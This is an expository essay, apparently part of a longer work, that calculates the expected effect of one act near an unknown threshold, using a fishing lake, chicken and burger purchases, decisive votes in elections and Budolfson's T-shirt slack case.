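In this version of the fishing village example, each of 1,000 villagers may take one extra fish, and a collapse does 1,000 units of harm. If all 1,000 take a fish and the lake collapses, the average harm is 1 unit per fish. One villager expects exactly 300 of the others to take a fish, so hers is pivotal if the threshold is 301.

With a uniform prior from 1 to 1,000, the probability of that is 1/1,000, and the expected effect of her fish is 1.

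Now suppose she has some evidence about the lake. Her prior is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 700 and a standard deviation of 100, so that she gives about a two-thirds chance to thresholds between 600 and 800. The height of a normal curve at x, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, is

f(x) = 0.3989/σ × exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²)

At x = 301, the height is 0.00399 × exp(−7.96), or about 0.0000014. Multiplying by 1,000 gives an expected effect of 0.0014. Using the height at 300 would give 0.0013. This far from the peak, one fish changes the answer by 4%. If instead 700 others each take a fish, the expected effect is 1,000 times the height at 701, or about 4.

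The villager probably doesn't know exactly how many others will act. Suppose she thinks their total is also normally distributed, with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 150, and that it is unrelated to the threshold. The gap is then normal too. Its mean is 700 − 300 = 400, and its standard deviation is √(100² + 150²), or about 180. The height of this curve at a gap of 1 is 0.00221 × exp(−2.449), or about 0.00019, and the expected effect is 0.19. (A little over 2% of the curve for the others' total falls below zero, which is impossible. Cutting that part off and rescaling the rest raises the answer to 0.20.)

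| Prior over the threshold | Extra fish the others take | Expected effect of one more |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 1 to 1,000 | 300 | 1 |
| Normal, mean 700, standard deviation 100 | 300 | 0.0014 |
| Normal, mean 700, standard deviation 100 | 700 | 4.0 |
| Normal, mean 700, standard deviation 100 | Normal, mean 300, standard deviation 150 | 0.19 |

Her best guess for the others' catch is 300 in both the second row and the last, but the expected effect is nearly 140 times larger in the last row. Almost all of that effect comes from cases she thinks unlikely, in which the lake can withstand less fishing than she expects and her neighbours catch more. Anyone who puts only their best guesses into the formula leaves these cases out. If her fish is pivotal, the threshold is most likely around 577.

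The normal prior also shows that 1/n can be correct on average but wrong at almost every position. Over the 1,000 positions, from no other fish to 999 other fish, the expected effects average almost exactly 1. But only 24 positions have an expected effect within 10% of 1. The expected effect is below 0.1 at 457 positions and about 4 near the peak.

When a large group acts as one, one has to add up the probability over the whole range the act covers, rather than multiply the density by the size of the act. Suppose 300 others take a fish each and then 100 more villagers decide together to do the same. Multiplying the height of the curve at 300 by 100 fish gives a 0.013% chance of causing the collapse. The true chance that the threshold lies between 300 and 400 is 0.13%, ten times as much, because the curve rises steeply over that stretch.

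### When the threshold and the total are related

Hedden points out in a note that someone could know little about the threshold or the others' total and still have reason to think the two are far apart. Suppose the villagers take more fish when the lake looks healthy, so that a high threshold usually goes with a high total. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the gap shrinks from 180 to 132 and the expected effect falls from 0.19 to 0.03. If the correlation is −0.5, perhaps because heavy fishing in the past has left both a weak lake and a habit of heavy fishing, the expected effect rises to 0.34. Even careful separate estimates of the threshold and the total are therefore not enough, and the villager also needs to estimate the gap between them.

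Hedden also says that as people learn more about the threshold and about what others will do, the expected effect of an act will probably fall, except in the rare case where they are right at the threshold. For example, suppose the villager in the last row of the table is about to learn exactly how many others will take a fish. There is about an 85% chance that this will bring her estimate below 0.19 and a 15% chance that it will raise her estimate, possibly to as much as 4. Before she learns the number, these possibilities average out to 0.19, so she can't lower her estimate in advance just because better information would probably lower it.

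### How closely other people's choices move together

The result in that example depends heavily on the standard deviation of 150, and a natural way of estimating the standard deviation would give a much smaller number. If each villager decides independently, with a 30% chance of taking a fish, the standard deviation of the total is only about 14.5, because individual choices mostly cancel out. Replacing 150 with 14.5 reduces the expected effect from 0.19 to 0.0016.

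Elections are the best-studied case of this problem. In *The Probability of Casting a Decisive Vote*, Le Breton, Lepelley and Smaoui (2014) compare two standard models. In the first, each of N voters decides by tossing a fair coin, and the chance that a given vote is decisive is about 0.8/√N, or 1 in 40 with 1,001 voters. In the second, all voters have the same unknown probability of voting for a given side, and every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Every vote total is then equally likely, so the chance is 1/N. They also study electorates divided into groups whose members influence each other or share a leaning. As the electorate grows, the chance still shrinks in proportion to 1/√N if the groups are small, such as families, but in proportion to 1/N if there are a few large blocs.

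The coin-tossing model produces a very narrow peak, so its estimates depend heavily on where one puts that peak. Ord's *Casting the Decisive Vote* describes two examples. John Banzhaf put the peak at exactly 50% and got a chance of about 1 in √n, where n is the number of voters. Jason Brennan put it a small distance away and got about 1 in 10^2,659 for an American presidential election. Even with 1,001 voters, if each of the other 1,000 independently has a 60% chance of backing the favourite, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 29 billion. If that 60% could instead be anything from 40% to 60%, the chance is about 1 in 200. Ord notes that there have already been events that, under Brennan's model, should not happen in the lifetime of the universe. In 1985, control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, with about 2.5 million voters, came down to a single vote in one province.

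Gelman and colleagues tested the coin-tossing model on the results of presidential elections in each American state from 1960 to 2000. Under the model, the winner's margin, as a share of the vote, would be proportional to the number of voters raised to the power of −0.5. The best-fitting power was −0.16, so large states had races almost as lopsided as small ones. The researchers then removed the national swings from the data and randomly regrouped congressional districts into imaginary states, which also removed the state and regional swings. The best-fitting power became −0.494. Real voters react to the same recessions and scandals, so a forecast that treats them as independent greatly understates the uncertainty about the total. Villagers are probably no more independent than voters, because they see the same fish prices.

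### The total so far and the final total

In the formula, S is the final total, as in Kagan's correction about the butcher's queue. A villager on the shore therefore needs to predict how many fish her neighbours will take later as well as count those already taken, although the counting is easier.

Using the count so far instead of the final total can make the estimate too low or too high. Suppose the threshold is again normal, with a mean of 700 and a standard deviation of 100, and others have taken 300 fish so far. If they will take 400 more, the expected effect of the villager's own fish is 4, nearly 3,000 times the 0.0014 she would get from the count so far. If others have taken 700 and will take another 250, she would get 4 from the count so far, but the expected effect at the final total of 950 is 0.17, because the lake will probably have collapsed with or without her fish.

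The count so far is still useful as evidence. If 700 extra fish are gone and the lake is healthy, the threshold must be higher than 700. The villager's prior gave that a probability of about one half, so the probabilities for all the higher thresholds roughly double, and the 0.17 becomes 0.34. With a uniform prior, surviving 300 fish raises the chance at each remaining position from 1/1,000 to 1/700. (This assumes that a collapse shows at once. If it takes years to appear, a healthy-looking lake is weaker evidence.)

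When a level can go down as well as up, S should be the most extreme level that the others would reach at any time, because the final total may be less extreme. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) models a resource that tips when its reserves fall below an unknown level. The resource can tip, and the manager can learn more about where the tipping point is, only when reserves reach a new low.

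Even a new extreme may do no lasting harm if it is brief. In *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems*, Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that a system can pass a tipping point for a limited time and still recover. For such systems, the calculation must include probabilities for both how far the level goes past the threshold and how long it stays there.

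### Acts that bring the crossing forward

Even if other people's acts will cross the threshold anyway, an early act may make the crossing happen sooner, as Norcross's extra vegetarian brings forward the next cut in chicken production. For a harm, the size of this effect is the damage the harm does in one extra unit of time, multiplied by how much sooner the act makes it start.

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) describes a game in which ten language models each receive 20 tokens a round and can put any number of them into a shared project. The project pays nothing until total contributions reach a hidden threshold of 800 tokens, and then it pays the group 400 tokens in every remaining round. Suppose the group puts in 100 tokens a round and is certain to reach 800 well before the end. An extra token has about a 1 in 100 chance of bringing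 the payments forward by a round, so on average it is worth 400/100 = 4 tokens to the group. The contributor gets a tenth of that, 0.4 tokens, which is less than the token it put in.

Usually a person doesn't know whether the others will cross the threshold, and has to add the two effects together:

expected effect = H × P(G = 1) + (h/r) × P(L < T ≤ S)

H is now the harm if the total crosses the threshold at the very end, and h is the additional harm for each year earlier that it does so. L is the total just after the person acts, and r is the number of acts other people perform each year. The second term covers the case in which the threshold still lies ahead when the person acts, but other people will reach it even without that act.

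In the lake example with the normal prior over the threshold, suppose a collapse does 1,000 units of harm if it comes at the very end, plus 20 for every year sooner. The others have taken 300 fish and go on taking 100 a year. One extra fish now brings any later crossing forward by a hundredth of a year, which adds 0.2 units of harm. If the others will stop at 700, there is about a 50% chance that they will cross the threshold anyway, so the expected harm from hastening the collapse is 0.1. This is small compared with the expected harm of 4 from the chance that the extra fish causes a collapse that would not otherwise happen.

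If all 999 other villagers will take a fish, the collapse is almost certain. One more fish determines whether it happens only if the threshold is exactly 1,000, and the expected harm from that possibility is 0.04. The expected harm from hastening the collapse is now the full 0.2, which brings the total to 0.24. A villager who took a thousandth of the collapse's harm of 1,000 as her effect, because her fish helped to cause it, would get 1, which is about four times too high.

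The word "cause" makes this mistake easy, because people often call something a cause of an event when it only made the event happen sooner, though they are less willing to do so when it delayed the event. *Hasteners and delayers* (2018) proposes that we judge one event to be a cause of another only if, without the first, the second could more easily have failed to happen. By that standard, a fish taken early may well count as a cause of the collapse, since it leaves the others less room to stop in time. But calling the fish a cause does not tell us the probability that the others would have stopped exactly one fish short, which the calculation needs.

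## When the average effect is a safe estimate

In the lake, which has a single threshold, the expected effect of taking one fish ranged from almost nothing to about four times the average, depending on how many other fish the villager expected people to take. The average is a safer estimate for the butcher's customer, because the butcher reorders after every 25 sales. She may know roughly how many sales there will be that day without knowing how far past a multiple of 25 the total will be.

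### Thresholds that repeat

Let T again be the number of sales between orders, as in Kagan's example. Suppose that the customer's belief about everyone else's purchases is a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Her purchase triggers an order if the others buy 24 chickens, or 49, or 74, and so on, so her chance of being pivotal is the sum of the heights of the bell curve at all these points. A curve that is wide compared with the spacing covers several of the points at once. Moving it to the right lowers it at some points and raises it at others, and the sum hardly changes. The Poisson summation formula, a standard result about sums over evenly spaced points, gives the size of the change. As long as s is more than about a quarter of T, the chance differs from 1/T by a fraction of at most about

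2 exp(−2π²s²/T²)

The exponent contains the square of s/T, so the error shrinks very quickly as the uncertainty grows. With crates of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.5, the error is about 1.4%. The table gives the lowest and highest expected effect of one purchase, in chickens, as the expected total moves from one multiple of 25 to the next.

| Standard deviation of other people's purchases | Lowest expected effect | Highest expected effect |
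|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.00003 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.915 | 1.085 |
| 12.5 | 0.986 | 1.014 |
| 25 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The top row is a milder version of Kagan's telephone call. If the customer expects the others' total to be 12 past a multiple of 25, give or take 2.5, her chance of triggering an order is about 2 in a million instead of 1 in 25. If she expects it to be 24 past, the chance is 16%.

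Few customers know that much. Suppose a shop sells about 150 chickens a day, and each of its many potential customers decides independently whether to drop in. The standard deviation of the total is then about √150, or 12, which is already enough to bring the expected effect within 2% of one chicken. In the lake example, treating people's choices as independent made the uncertainty far too small and the estimate badly wrong. The same mistake does no harm here, because even the understated uncertainty is large enough.

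Philosophers and mathematicians call this kind of reasoning the method of arbitrary functions. De Canson (2022), in *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, traces it to Johannes von Kries and Henri Poincaré in the late nineteenth century and explains it with a wheel of alternating red and black wedges. The speed of the spin determines where the wheel stops. Slightly faster spins reach the next wedge, so any small range of speeds contains about as many that end on red as on black. If the probability also varies smoothly with speed, red and black are about equally likely, whatever the exact shape of the probability curve. With narrower wedges, the result still holds when the curve has more bumps.

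De Canson warns that the method can't derive probabilities from the wheel's mechanics unless someone supplies a probability for each speed. The customer likewise needs some belief about total sales. But she no longer needs Kagan's assumption that ignorance makes all 25 remainders equally likely, because almost any smooth and fairly wide belief about the total makes them nearly so.

Her uncertainty is wider still if unsold chickens stay in stock. Kagan's butcher starts a new count every day, but McMullen and Halteman (2018) point out in *Against Inefficacy Objections* that a purchase that triggers no order today still changes the stock, which can affect a later order. (Votes do not carry over to the next election.) Orders then depend on total sales over many days. If daily sales vary independently with a standard deviation of only 2.5, sales over 25 days have a standard deviation of 12.5.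 Even a customer who could predict today's sales almost exactly would still have an expected effect close to one chicken over the month.

### 4,560 burgers per steer

Aylsworth and Pham build a model of repeated thresholds around Jack, who eats a burger at the American chain In-N-Out every Friday. They assume that the chain slaughters its own cattle and ignores large economic shocks. An average steer yields 570 pounds of usable beef, which makes 4,560 two-ounce burgers. To allow for waste, they multiply this by a number w between 0 and 1. If the chain has c customers a day, it must slaughter

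⌈c/(4,560w)⌉

steers, where the brackets mean that one rounds up to a whole number. With 10 million customers and w = 0.9, that is 2,437 steers. Jack's burger makes a difference only if one customer fewer would lower the rounded number. Aylsworth and Pham put the chance of this at 1/(4,560w), or about 1 in 4,100 when w is 0.9, whatever the number of customers.

They reach this figure by assuming that Jack, "absent any other information", has no reason to expect any particular number of customers, and that the number of customers is unrelated to the amount of waste. The figure can still be nearly right if Jack knows more than this. If the standard deviation of his estimate is half the spacing, or about 2,050 customers, the chance is within about 1.4% of their figure. That standard deviation is only 0.02% of 10 million customers, and the total would vary by more than this even if all the customers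 decided independently.

Multiplying the chance by one steer gives 1/(4,560w) of a steer per burger, which is the average effect. The model therefore supports Kagan's estimate. Aylsworth and Pham are troubled by how much the moral verdict then depends on incidental facts. If better growth hormones raised the yield to 600 pounds, a steer would make 4,800 burgers, and each burger would be a little less objectionable. If Jack ate chicken sandwiches instead, the verdict would change far more, because one chicken feeds only two or three people. Giving up a weekly sandwich would save a bird about every other week. Aylsworth and Pham find it odd that an animal's size matters so much, but a consequentialist can accept this, because eating chicken kills many more animals than eating the same weight of beef.

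They also overstate the case when they describe Jack as highly unlikely to affect a single steer even if he eats a burger every Friday for thirty years. He would eat about 1,560 burgers, and if each has a 1 in 4,100 chance of making a difference, the chance that at least one does is about 32%.

### What the chicken market does

The burger model assumes that production follows sales. Most chicken reaches customers through supermarkets, wholesalers, processing plants and contract farms, so a small change in sales might not affect production. The economist McMullen and the philosopher Halteman argue that long supply chains respond well to demand. Supermarkets record every sale at the checkout and reorder automatically. Large distributors track how fast chickens sell across their networks, and their thin profit margins give them a strong reason to avoid waste.

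Critics point out that most farms raise as many birds as they have room for, whatever the price. McMullen and Halteman agree, but they expect the response to lower demand to come from the few farms that are barely making a living. Some of these farms lose a contract, wait longer for their next flock or leave the business. This can take six months to a year.

They also estimate the size of a threshold. An average large American farm raises 329,000 chickens a year, or about 900 a day. If the smallest change a distributor can make is to delay one farm's next flock by a day, buying one chicken has about a 1 in 900 chance of changing production by a block of 900 birds. The expected effect is one bird, and it would be the same for any block size, provided that shoppers' uncertainty about the distributor's sales is at least about half the block. A distributor that sells a million birds a week easily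 meets this condition, since independent customers alone would give its weekly sales a standard deviation of about 1,000.

This describes how competitive markets usually work, with some facts about poultry farming, but doesn't measure how production responds to demand. Economists have measured that response as *cumulative elasticity*, the share of an increase in demand that turns into extra production after prices have adjusted. *Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) uses an estimate of 0.76 for chicken from *Compassion, by the Pound*, a 2011 book by the economists F. Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk. If new customers want a million more chickens, the price rises a little, other shoppers buy fewer, and production goes up by about 760,000.

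In the simplest model of a market, this share is

eₛ/(eₛ + e_d)

where eₛ is the percentage by which producers raise output when the price goes up by 1%, and e_d is the percentage by which shoppers cut their purchases. A share of 0.76 means that producers respond about three times as strongly as shoppers. McMullen and Halteman expect a share close to 1 in the long run, because farmers can move land, labour and feed into or out of chicken production if they have enough time. They admit that they have no accurate studies of long-run supply in particular meat industries to confirm this.

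Whether the expected effect is 1 or 0.76 makes little difference to Kagan's conclusion. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that even an effect of 0.25 would be like cutting a chicken's time on a factory farm from 40 days to 10. Someone who thinks that 40 days of suffering far outweigh the pleasure of a meal would probably think the same about 10.

### From a million chickens to one

An elasticity describes large changes, so a critic could agree that a million extra purchases lead to 760,000 more chickens and still deny that one extra purchase has any appreciable expected effect.

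Isaacs and colleagues reply by adding up the effects of successive purchases, as Gibbard did for people who cheat on their use of gas. If the effects of a million purchases add up to 760,000 chickens, they can't all be below 0.76. So if a shopper's own purchase has a far smaller expected effect, some later purchases must have a far larger one. But a million extra chickens in a week, spread across the United States, come to fewer than three per supermarket, and the average supermarket sells more than a thousand. For the expected effect of a purchase at her shop to change that much, either three more sales there or sales at thousands of distant shops would have to change it. Both seem unlikely. An employee who knows a shop's ordering rules and monthly sales might have good reason to think that a purchase there is unusually ineffective, but ordinary shoppers don't have such information.

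The same reasoning applies to losses along the supply chain. Isaacs and colleagues imagine shops that send changes in their orders by carrier pigeon and wholesalers that pass them on by skywriting, each with a 10% success rate. Only 1% of purchases would have their full effect on the farm. On average, a million purchases would lose the same proportion of their effect as a single purchase. If a large increase in demand raises production by 76% of that increase, such losses cannot be reducing the expected effect of a single purchase to almost nothing.

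Their other argument works even if neighbouring purchases have very different effects. Suppose a shopper thinks Americans will eat between 9 and 10 billion chickens this year, with every total in that range equally likely. When she averages the effect of one more purchase over the range, the production levels at the intermediate totals cancel, as in Hedden's calculation for the torture machine. The expected effect of her purchase is therefore the difference in production between 9 and 10 billion purchases, divided by a billion. It doesn't matter if production stays flat for long stretches and then jumps, because she doesn't know where on the curve she is.

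For beliefs that aren't uniform, Isaacs and colleagues prove a lower limit. Let E₁ be the expected number of extra chickens that farms raise because of one purchase, and E_N the number because of N purchases. Then

E₁ ≥ E_N/N − bt

Here t measures how narrow the shopper's belief is. For a belief with a single peak, t is the probability of the most likely stretch of N consecutive totals. The number b limits sudden jumps, so that N more purchases from any starting total never raise expected production by more than b × N. The proof also assumes that extra purchases never reduce production.

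In the paper's example, the shopper's belief is a normal distribution around 9.6 billion with a standard deviation of 10 million, N is a million, and b is 2. The most likely stretch of a million totals has a probability of 0.04, so one purchase leads to at least 0.76 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.68 extra chickens in expectation.

This calculation assumes that the elasticity of 0.76 applies to a change of one million chickens in a year's total of 9.6 billion, or about 0.01%. Economists usually have to work with larger changes. If the elasticity were reliable only for changes of 10 million or more, t would rise to 0.38 and the lower limit would fall to zero. But few shoppers can predict national consumption so precisely. For the shopper who considers every total from 9 to 10 billion equally likely, N can be as large as 100 million, and the limit is still 0.56.

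The theorem also assumes that total purchases don't help predict how producers respond. That assumption would fail if producers knew roughly how much people were going to buy and set their reorder points well away from that amount.

### A lower limit for a single threshold

A lake collapses only once, so uncertainty about the total doesn't automatically bring the expected effect close to the average. But a person can often still set a lower limit on the expected effect. To do so, they need to believe that the density of the gap between the threshold and the others' total has a single peak, meaning that gaps never become more likely as they get further from the most likely one.

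If the peak is not at zero, it lies on one side of zero. On the other side, the density can only fall or stay level as one moves away from zero, so it is never higher than it is at zero itself. Suppose that this side extends for at most L units and has probability q. Its average density is then at least q/L, and the density at zero must be at least as high. The person may not be sure which side has the peak, but q cannot be less than p, the probability of the less likely side. So

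f(0) ≥ p/L

and a small act of size a has an expected effect of at least about H × a × p/L, where H is the size of the harm.

In the village of 1,000 people, the gap can't be more than about 1,000 fish in either direction. Suppose a villager thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the others will cause a collapse without her, and at least a 10% chance that they won't. If her belief is single-peaked, she has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of being pivotal. If a collapse does 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm from her fish is at least 0.1 units, a tenth of the average.

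The expected harm can be much higher than the lower limit. For the villager who expected a gap of 400, with a standard deviation of about 180, the chance that the others would cause a collapse without her was 1.3%. That gives a lower limit of 0.013 units, but the expected harm was 0.19. The limit is low because it allows for the worst case, in which the probability on the less likely side is spread evenly to the end of the scale.

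Someone who knows more can use a shorter stretch of the scale. If a stretch of length ℓ starts at zero, runs away from the peak, and has probability q, the density at zero is at least q/ℓ. This helps when the scale has no natural end, as with the phosphorus that farms drain into a lake. Suppose a farmer thinks total phosphorus will most likely stay below the threshold, but sees a 10% chance that the other farms will exceed it by up to 2,000 kilograms. The density at zero is then at least 0.1/2,000 = 0.00005 per kilogram. A farm that adds 50 kilograms therefore has at least a 0.25% chance of tipping the lake. If tipping would cause $10 million in damage, the farm's expected effect is at least $25,000 in damage.

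The limit is of little use when p is tiny. The villager with the normal prior who was sure that 300 others would take a fish put the probability of a collapse without her at only 0.00003. Her belief had a single peak, but her expected effect was only about 0.0014.

### Votes in elections that either side could win

Ord uses this argument to set a lower limit on the chance of casting a decisive vote. In a two-candidate election with n other voters, there are about n/2 possible results on each side of a tie. If the probability distribution over results has a single peak, and the underdog's chance of winning is p, the chance of a decisive vote is at least p/(n/2), or 2p/n. If the candidates are evenly matched, p is 1/2 and the lower limit is 1/n.

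If a measure needs a two-thirds majority, the longer side of the threshold covers two thirds of the possible results, so the lower limit is p/(2n/3). For elections in two stages, Ord multiplies the limits for each stage. Suppose the underdog in a constituency of n₁ people has a 25% chance of winning there, and the national underdog has a 10% chance of winning most of the n₂ equally weighted constituencies if this one is tied. One vote then has at least a 1/(2n₁) chance of deciding the constituency, and the constituency has at least a 1/(5n₂) chance of deciding the national result. The vote therefore has at least a 1/(10n₁n₂) chance of deciding the national result, which is about 0.1 divided by the size of the whole electorate.

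*Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (Barnett 2020) gives a stronger limit. Its first premise, Partial Unimodality, is that the leading candidate is at least as likely to get exactly half of the other votes as to get any particular smaller share. In defense of this premise, Barnett argues that a poll result of 53% is most likely if true support is 53%, slightly less likely if it is 52% or 54%, and very unlikely if it is 30%. So someone who sees the poll should think true support is most likely to be near 53%, with values further away less likely.

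Barnett's other premise, Narrow Upsets, is that if the leader fails to win a majority, there is at least an even chance that the margin is within ten percentage points. He found 12 upsets in American Senate races from 2010 to 2018, and the margin was no more than ten points in 11 of them.

Suppose that a million other people vote and the underdog has a 10% chance of winning. The leader has at least a 5% chance of getting between 45% and 50% of the vote. That range contains 50,000 possible results, and a tie is at least as likely as any of the others. The chance of a tie is therefore at least 0.05/50,000, or one in a million. In general, if u is the underdog's chance of winning and N is the number of voters, the chance of a decisive vote is at least 10u/N.

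| Underdog's chance of winning | Lower limit from a single peak alone | Lower limit if upsets are also usually narrow |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1/N | 5/N |
| 10% | 0.2/N | 1/N |
| 1% | 0.02/N | 0.1/N |

Barnett uses his limit to argue that voting is often worth the trouble for someone who cares about everyone's welfare. He assumes that a coin toss settles ties, so a decisive vote changes a candidate's chance of winning by only one half. If the better candidate would benefit each of N citizens by b on average, and the chance of a decisive vote is at least 1/N, the expected benefit of voting is at least b/2. That exceeds the burden of voting whenever b is more than twice that burden.

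He then returns to Jason Brennan's example of a presidential election with about 122 million voters, in which the better candidate is worth $33 billion to the public. Under Brennan's coin-tossing model, the expected benefit of one vote is far less than a trillionth of a cent, but it is at least $135 if the vote has at least a 1/N chance of being decisive.

In some elections, the underdog has less than a 10% chance of winning. Andrew Gelman and his readers discuss one such election, the presidential vote in California, in *A new argument for estimating the probability* (Gelman 2024), a blog post about Ord's limit. Gelman expects 15 to 20 million people to vote there, but puts the chance of a tie at much less than 1 in 20 million. This is consistent with Ord's formula, because the Republican candidate has almost no chance of winning California.

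### Beliefs with two peaks

*The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker* (Liron and Enoch 2023) accepts most of Barnett's argument but questions Partial Unimodality. In one example, a candidate, Daisy, has 52% support in the polls, but some voters are hard for pollsters to reach. If the pollsters have corrected for this, she will get about 52%, and if they haven't, about 48%. A result of 48% may then be more likely than a tie. The same could happen if a terrorist attack just before the election would turn 4% of voters against her, or if a religious leader who controls 4% of the vote might change his mind. In another example, polls that show a close race encourage members of a minority group to turn out for her opponent.

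Liron and Enoch find some support for such cases in studies of real elections. In 2016, for example, some American polls included too few white voters without college degrees, and support swung late to Donald Trump. They also cite Nate Silver's forecast for the 2014 Senate elections, in which the Republicans were most likely to win 52 seats but more likely to win 49 or 50 than 51. That example is weaker than it looks, because Barnett's premise is about shares of the vote in one election, while Silver forecast the number of seats won in many separate races. Liron and Enoch do not claim to know how often the premise fails.

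Even when Partial Unimodality fails, the chance of a tie may not be small. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the polls are right and a 20% chance of the mistake, and that the result is normally distributed around 52% in the first case and 48% in the second, with a standard deviation of one percentage point in each. A result of 48% is then more likely than 50%, so Partial Unimodality is false. Yet the chance of a decisive vote is about 5.4/N, which is higher than Barnett's limit for an even race. It falls below 1/N only if the standard deviation in each case is less than about 0.7 points. With a standard deviation of half a point, it is only 0.03/N. Two peaks would therefore make voting pointless only if a voter could predict the result very precisely in each case without knowing which case was the actual one, and few election forecasts are that precise.

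Ord had already considered beliefs with two peaks. A voter might expect a landslide without knowing for whom, and think that the likely loser has a 5% chance in either case. The limit is then 2 × 0.05/n, or 1/(10n), the same as if she knew who the favourite was. More generally, one can work out the limit for each case and average the results, weighted by the probability of each case. The same method works for other thresholds when people's beliefs about them have two peaks, perhaps including the threshold for an AI catastrophe.

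In correspondence with Liron and Enoch, Barnett replied that a second peak matters only if voters know about it. Liron and Enoch tentatively suggest that uncertainty about the shape of the probabilities may differ from ordinary uncertainty about the result, so that a voter can't simply average over it. For calculating an expected effect, Barnett's reply seems right. A voter who thinks the polls may be wrong, but doesn't know by how much or in which direction, should spread her probability over many possible errors, which tends to raise the probability of results between the peaks. But Liron and Enoch point out that voters sometimes know a lot about their own state or county. Someone who knows that a local leader is about to tell 4% of the electorate how to vote has a reason to expect two peaks and knows roughly where they are.

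## Known slack: Budolfson's T-shirt case and Hedden's reply

The average effect is a bad estimate for people who know that the final total will stay well away from any threshold. Budolfson argues that buyers in real markets often know this. They may have no exact figures, but they know that markets contain *slack*, which is spare capacity or waste that absorbs small changes before they reach a threshold. (His own word is "buffers".)

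In Budolfson's example, Richard prints paper T-shirts in his basement with the slogan "Hooray for consequentialism!" and sells them online. The shirts cost almost nothing to make, so he prints 20,000 at the start of every month, although for many years he has sold only between 14,000 and 16,000 a month. He sells the rest at about cost to a neighbour, who burns them in a stove. No stock carries over, because the paper is so thin that the shirts fall apart within a month. If Richard sells more than 18,000 shirts this month, he will print 25,000 next month. Otherwise he will print 20,000 again.

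Richard's rule adds 5,000 shirts once sales reach 18,001. For one purchase to add one shirt in expectation, as Kagan's reasoning suggests, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of being pivotal. But it is pivotal only if exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt, and given Richard's sales history, this is far less likely than 1 in 5,000. Budolfson concludes that the expected effect is "essentially zero".

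Kagan had already accepted that his conclusion fails for a customer who learns by telephone exactly how many other people will buy. Richard's customer knows much less. She can't predict the total to within a thousand shirts, but she can tell it will be well below the threshold.

### Two arguments from ignorance

Budolfson describes two arguments that Singer, Norcross and Kagan might have had in mind. He says that the conclusion of one of them does not follow from its premises. In that argument, you know that the number of people who will act lies within a range of n people, and that n people acting would have a total effect of E, but you don't know how many will act. Its conclusion is that the expected effect of your own act is E/n.

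Suppose one of Richard's customers knows that between 14,000 and 19,000 other people will buy a shirt. Richard prints 5,000 more shirts if sales are at the top of this 5,000-purchase range than if they are at the bottom. The customer doesn't know the total, so both premises are true, and the argument implies that her purchase adds one shirt. The conclusion is false because the total is almost certainly below 16,000.

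The argument Budolfson calls unsound starts from the fact that the average effect of the acts is E/n, adds the false premise that you have no further evidence about the effect of your own act, and again concludes that your expected effect is E/n. He allows that some principle of indifference might justify this conclusion for a person who knew only the average, but says that people in real markets and elections generally know more.

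The premise that the customer has no further evidence is stronger than Kagan's conclusion requires. The butcher's customer could predict the day's sales with a standard deviation of only 12.5 chickens and still have an expected effect within 2% of one chicken. Further evidence makes a difference only if it lets the customer estimate the total fairly precisely compared with the distance between thresholds.

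It also matters which purchases one averages over. If 5,000 more people than usual bought shirts, Richard would print 5,000 more, or one per extra purchase. But if all of his usual 15,000 customers stayed away this month, he would still print 20,000 shirts under his rule, so the average effect of their purchases on next month's printing is zero. Michaelson, in *Act Consequentialism and Inefficacy*, imagines an extreme version called Chicken Demon. An eccentric billionaire with unlimited money loves torturing chickens, so he raises as many as the world's resources permit and sells the carcasses as a by-product. Neither one purchase nor all purchases together affect the number of chickens. Chappell observes in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) that arguments of this sort count equally against a collective boycott. Slack separates the expected effect from the average effect only if it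 absorbs one purchase but not a million. In Richard's case, it does so only for purchases on top of his usual sales.

### One chance in 82 billion

Budolfson does not calculate the chance of being pivotal, but one can do so with some assumed numbers. Let the customer's belief about other people's purchases be a normal distribution with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, which puts about 95% of months in Richard's usual range. The threshold is then six standard deviations above the mean, and the height of the curve at 18,000 is

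0.3989/500 × exp(−3,000²/(2 × 500²)) ≈ 0.000000000012

The chance of this is about 1 in 82 billion. Multiplying it by 5,000 shirts gives an expected effect of about 0.00000006 of a shirt, or roughly one sixteen-millionth of a shirt.

Nobody should trust that figure. The model implies that sales pass 18,000 about once in a billion months, and Richard's records might cover only 120. A celebrity might wear one of his shirts on television, or a philosophy conference might order 4,000 of them. Suppose the customer gives a 1% weight to the possibility that the model is wrong, and that in this case sales are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40,000. The chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy is then about

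0.01 × 1/40,000 = 1/4,000,000

and the expected effect is 0.00125 of a shirt. This is about 20,000 times the earlier figure, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance of a mistake.

One can defend a weight of about 1% with Laplace's rule of succession, which starts from a uniform prior over the chance of a surprise in a given month. After 120 months without one, the rule gives a chance of 1/122, or 0.8%, for the next month.

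| Belief about other people's purchases | Expected effect of one purchase, in shirts |
|---|---|
| Normal, mean 15,000, standard deviation 500 | 0.00000006 |
| Normal, mean 15,000, standard deviation 750 | 0.0009 |
| Normal, mean 15,000, standard deviation 1,000 | 0.022 |
| 99% normal with standard deviation 500, 1% uniform from 0 to 40,000 | 0.00125 |
| Uniform from 0 to 40,000 | 0.125 |

Doubling the standard deviation from 500 to 1,000 multiplies the expected effect by about 365,000. When the threshold is far outside past experience, the expected effect depends almost entirely on how likely a surprise is and how large it could be. Thinking about what could cause a surprise is therefore a better way to improve the estimate than measuring ordinary months more precisely. The coin-tossing model of elections goes wrong in the same way, because it treats the uncertainty it leaves out as zero.

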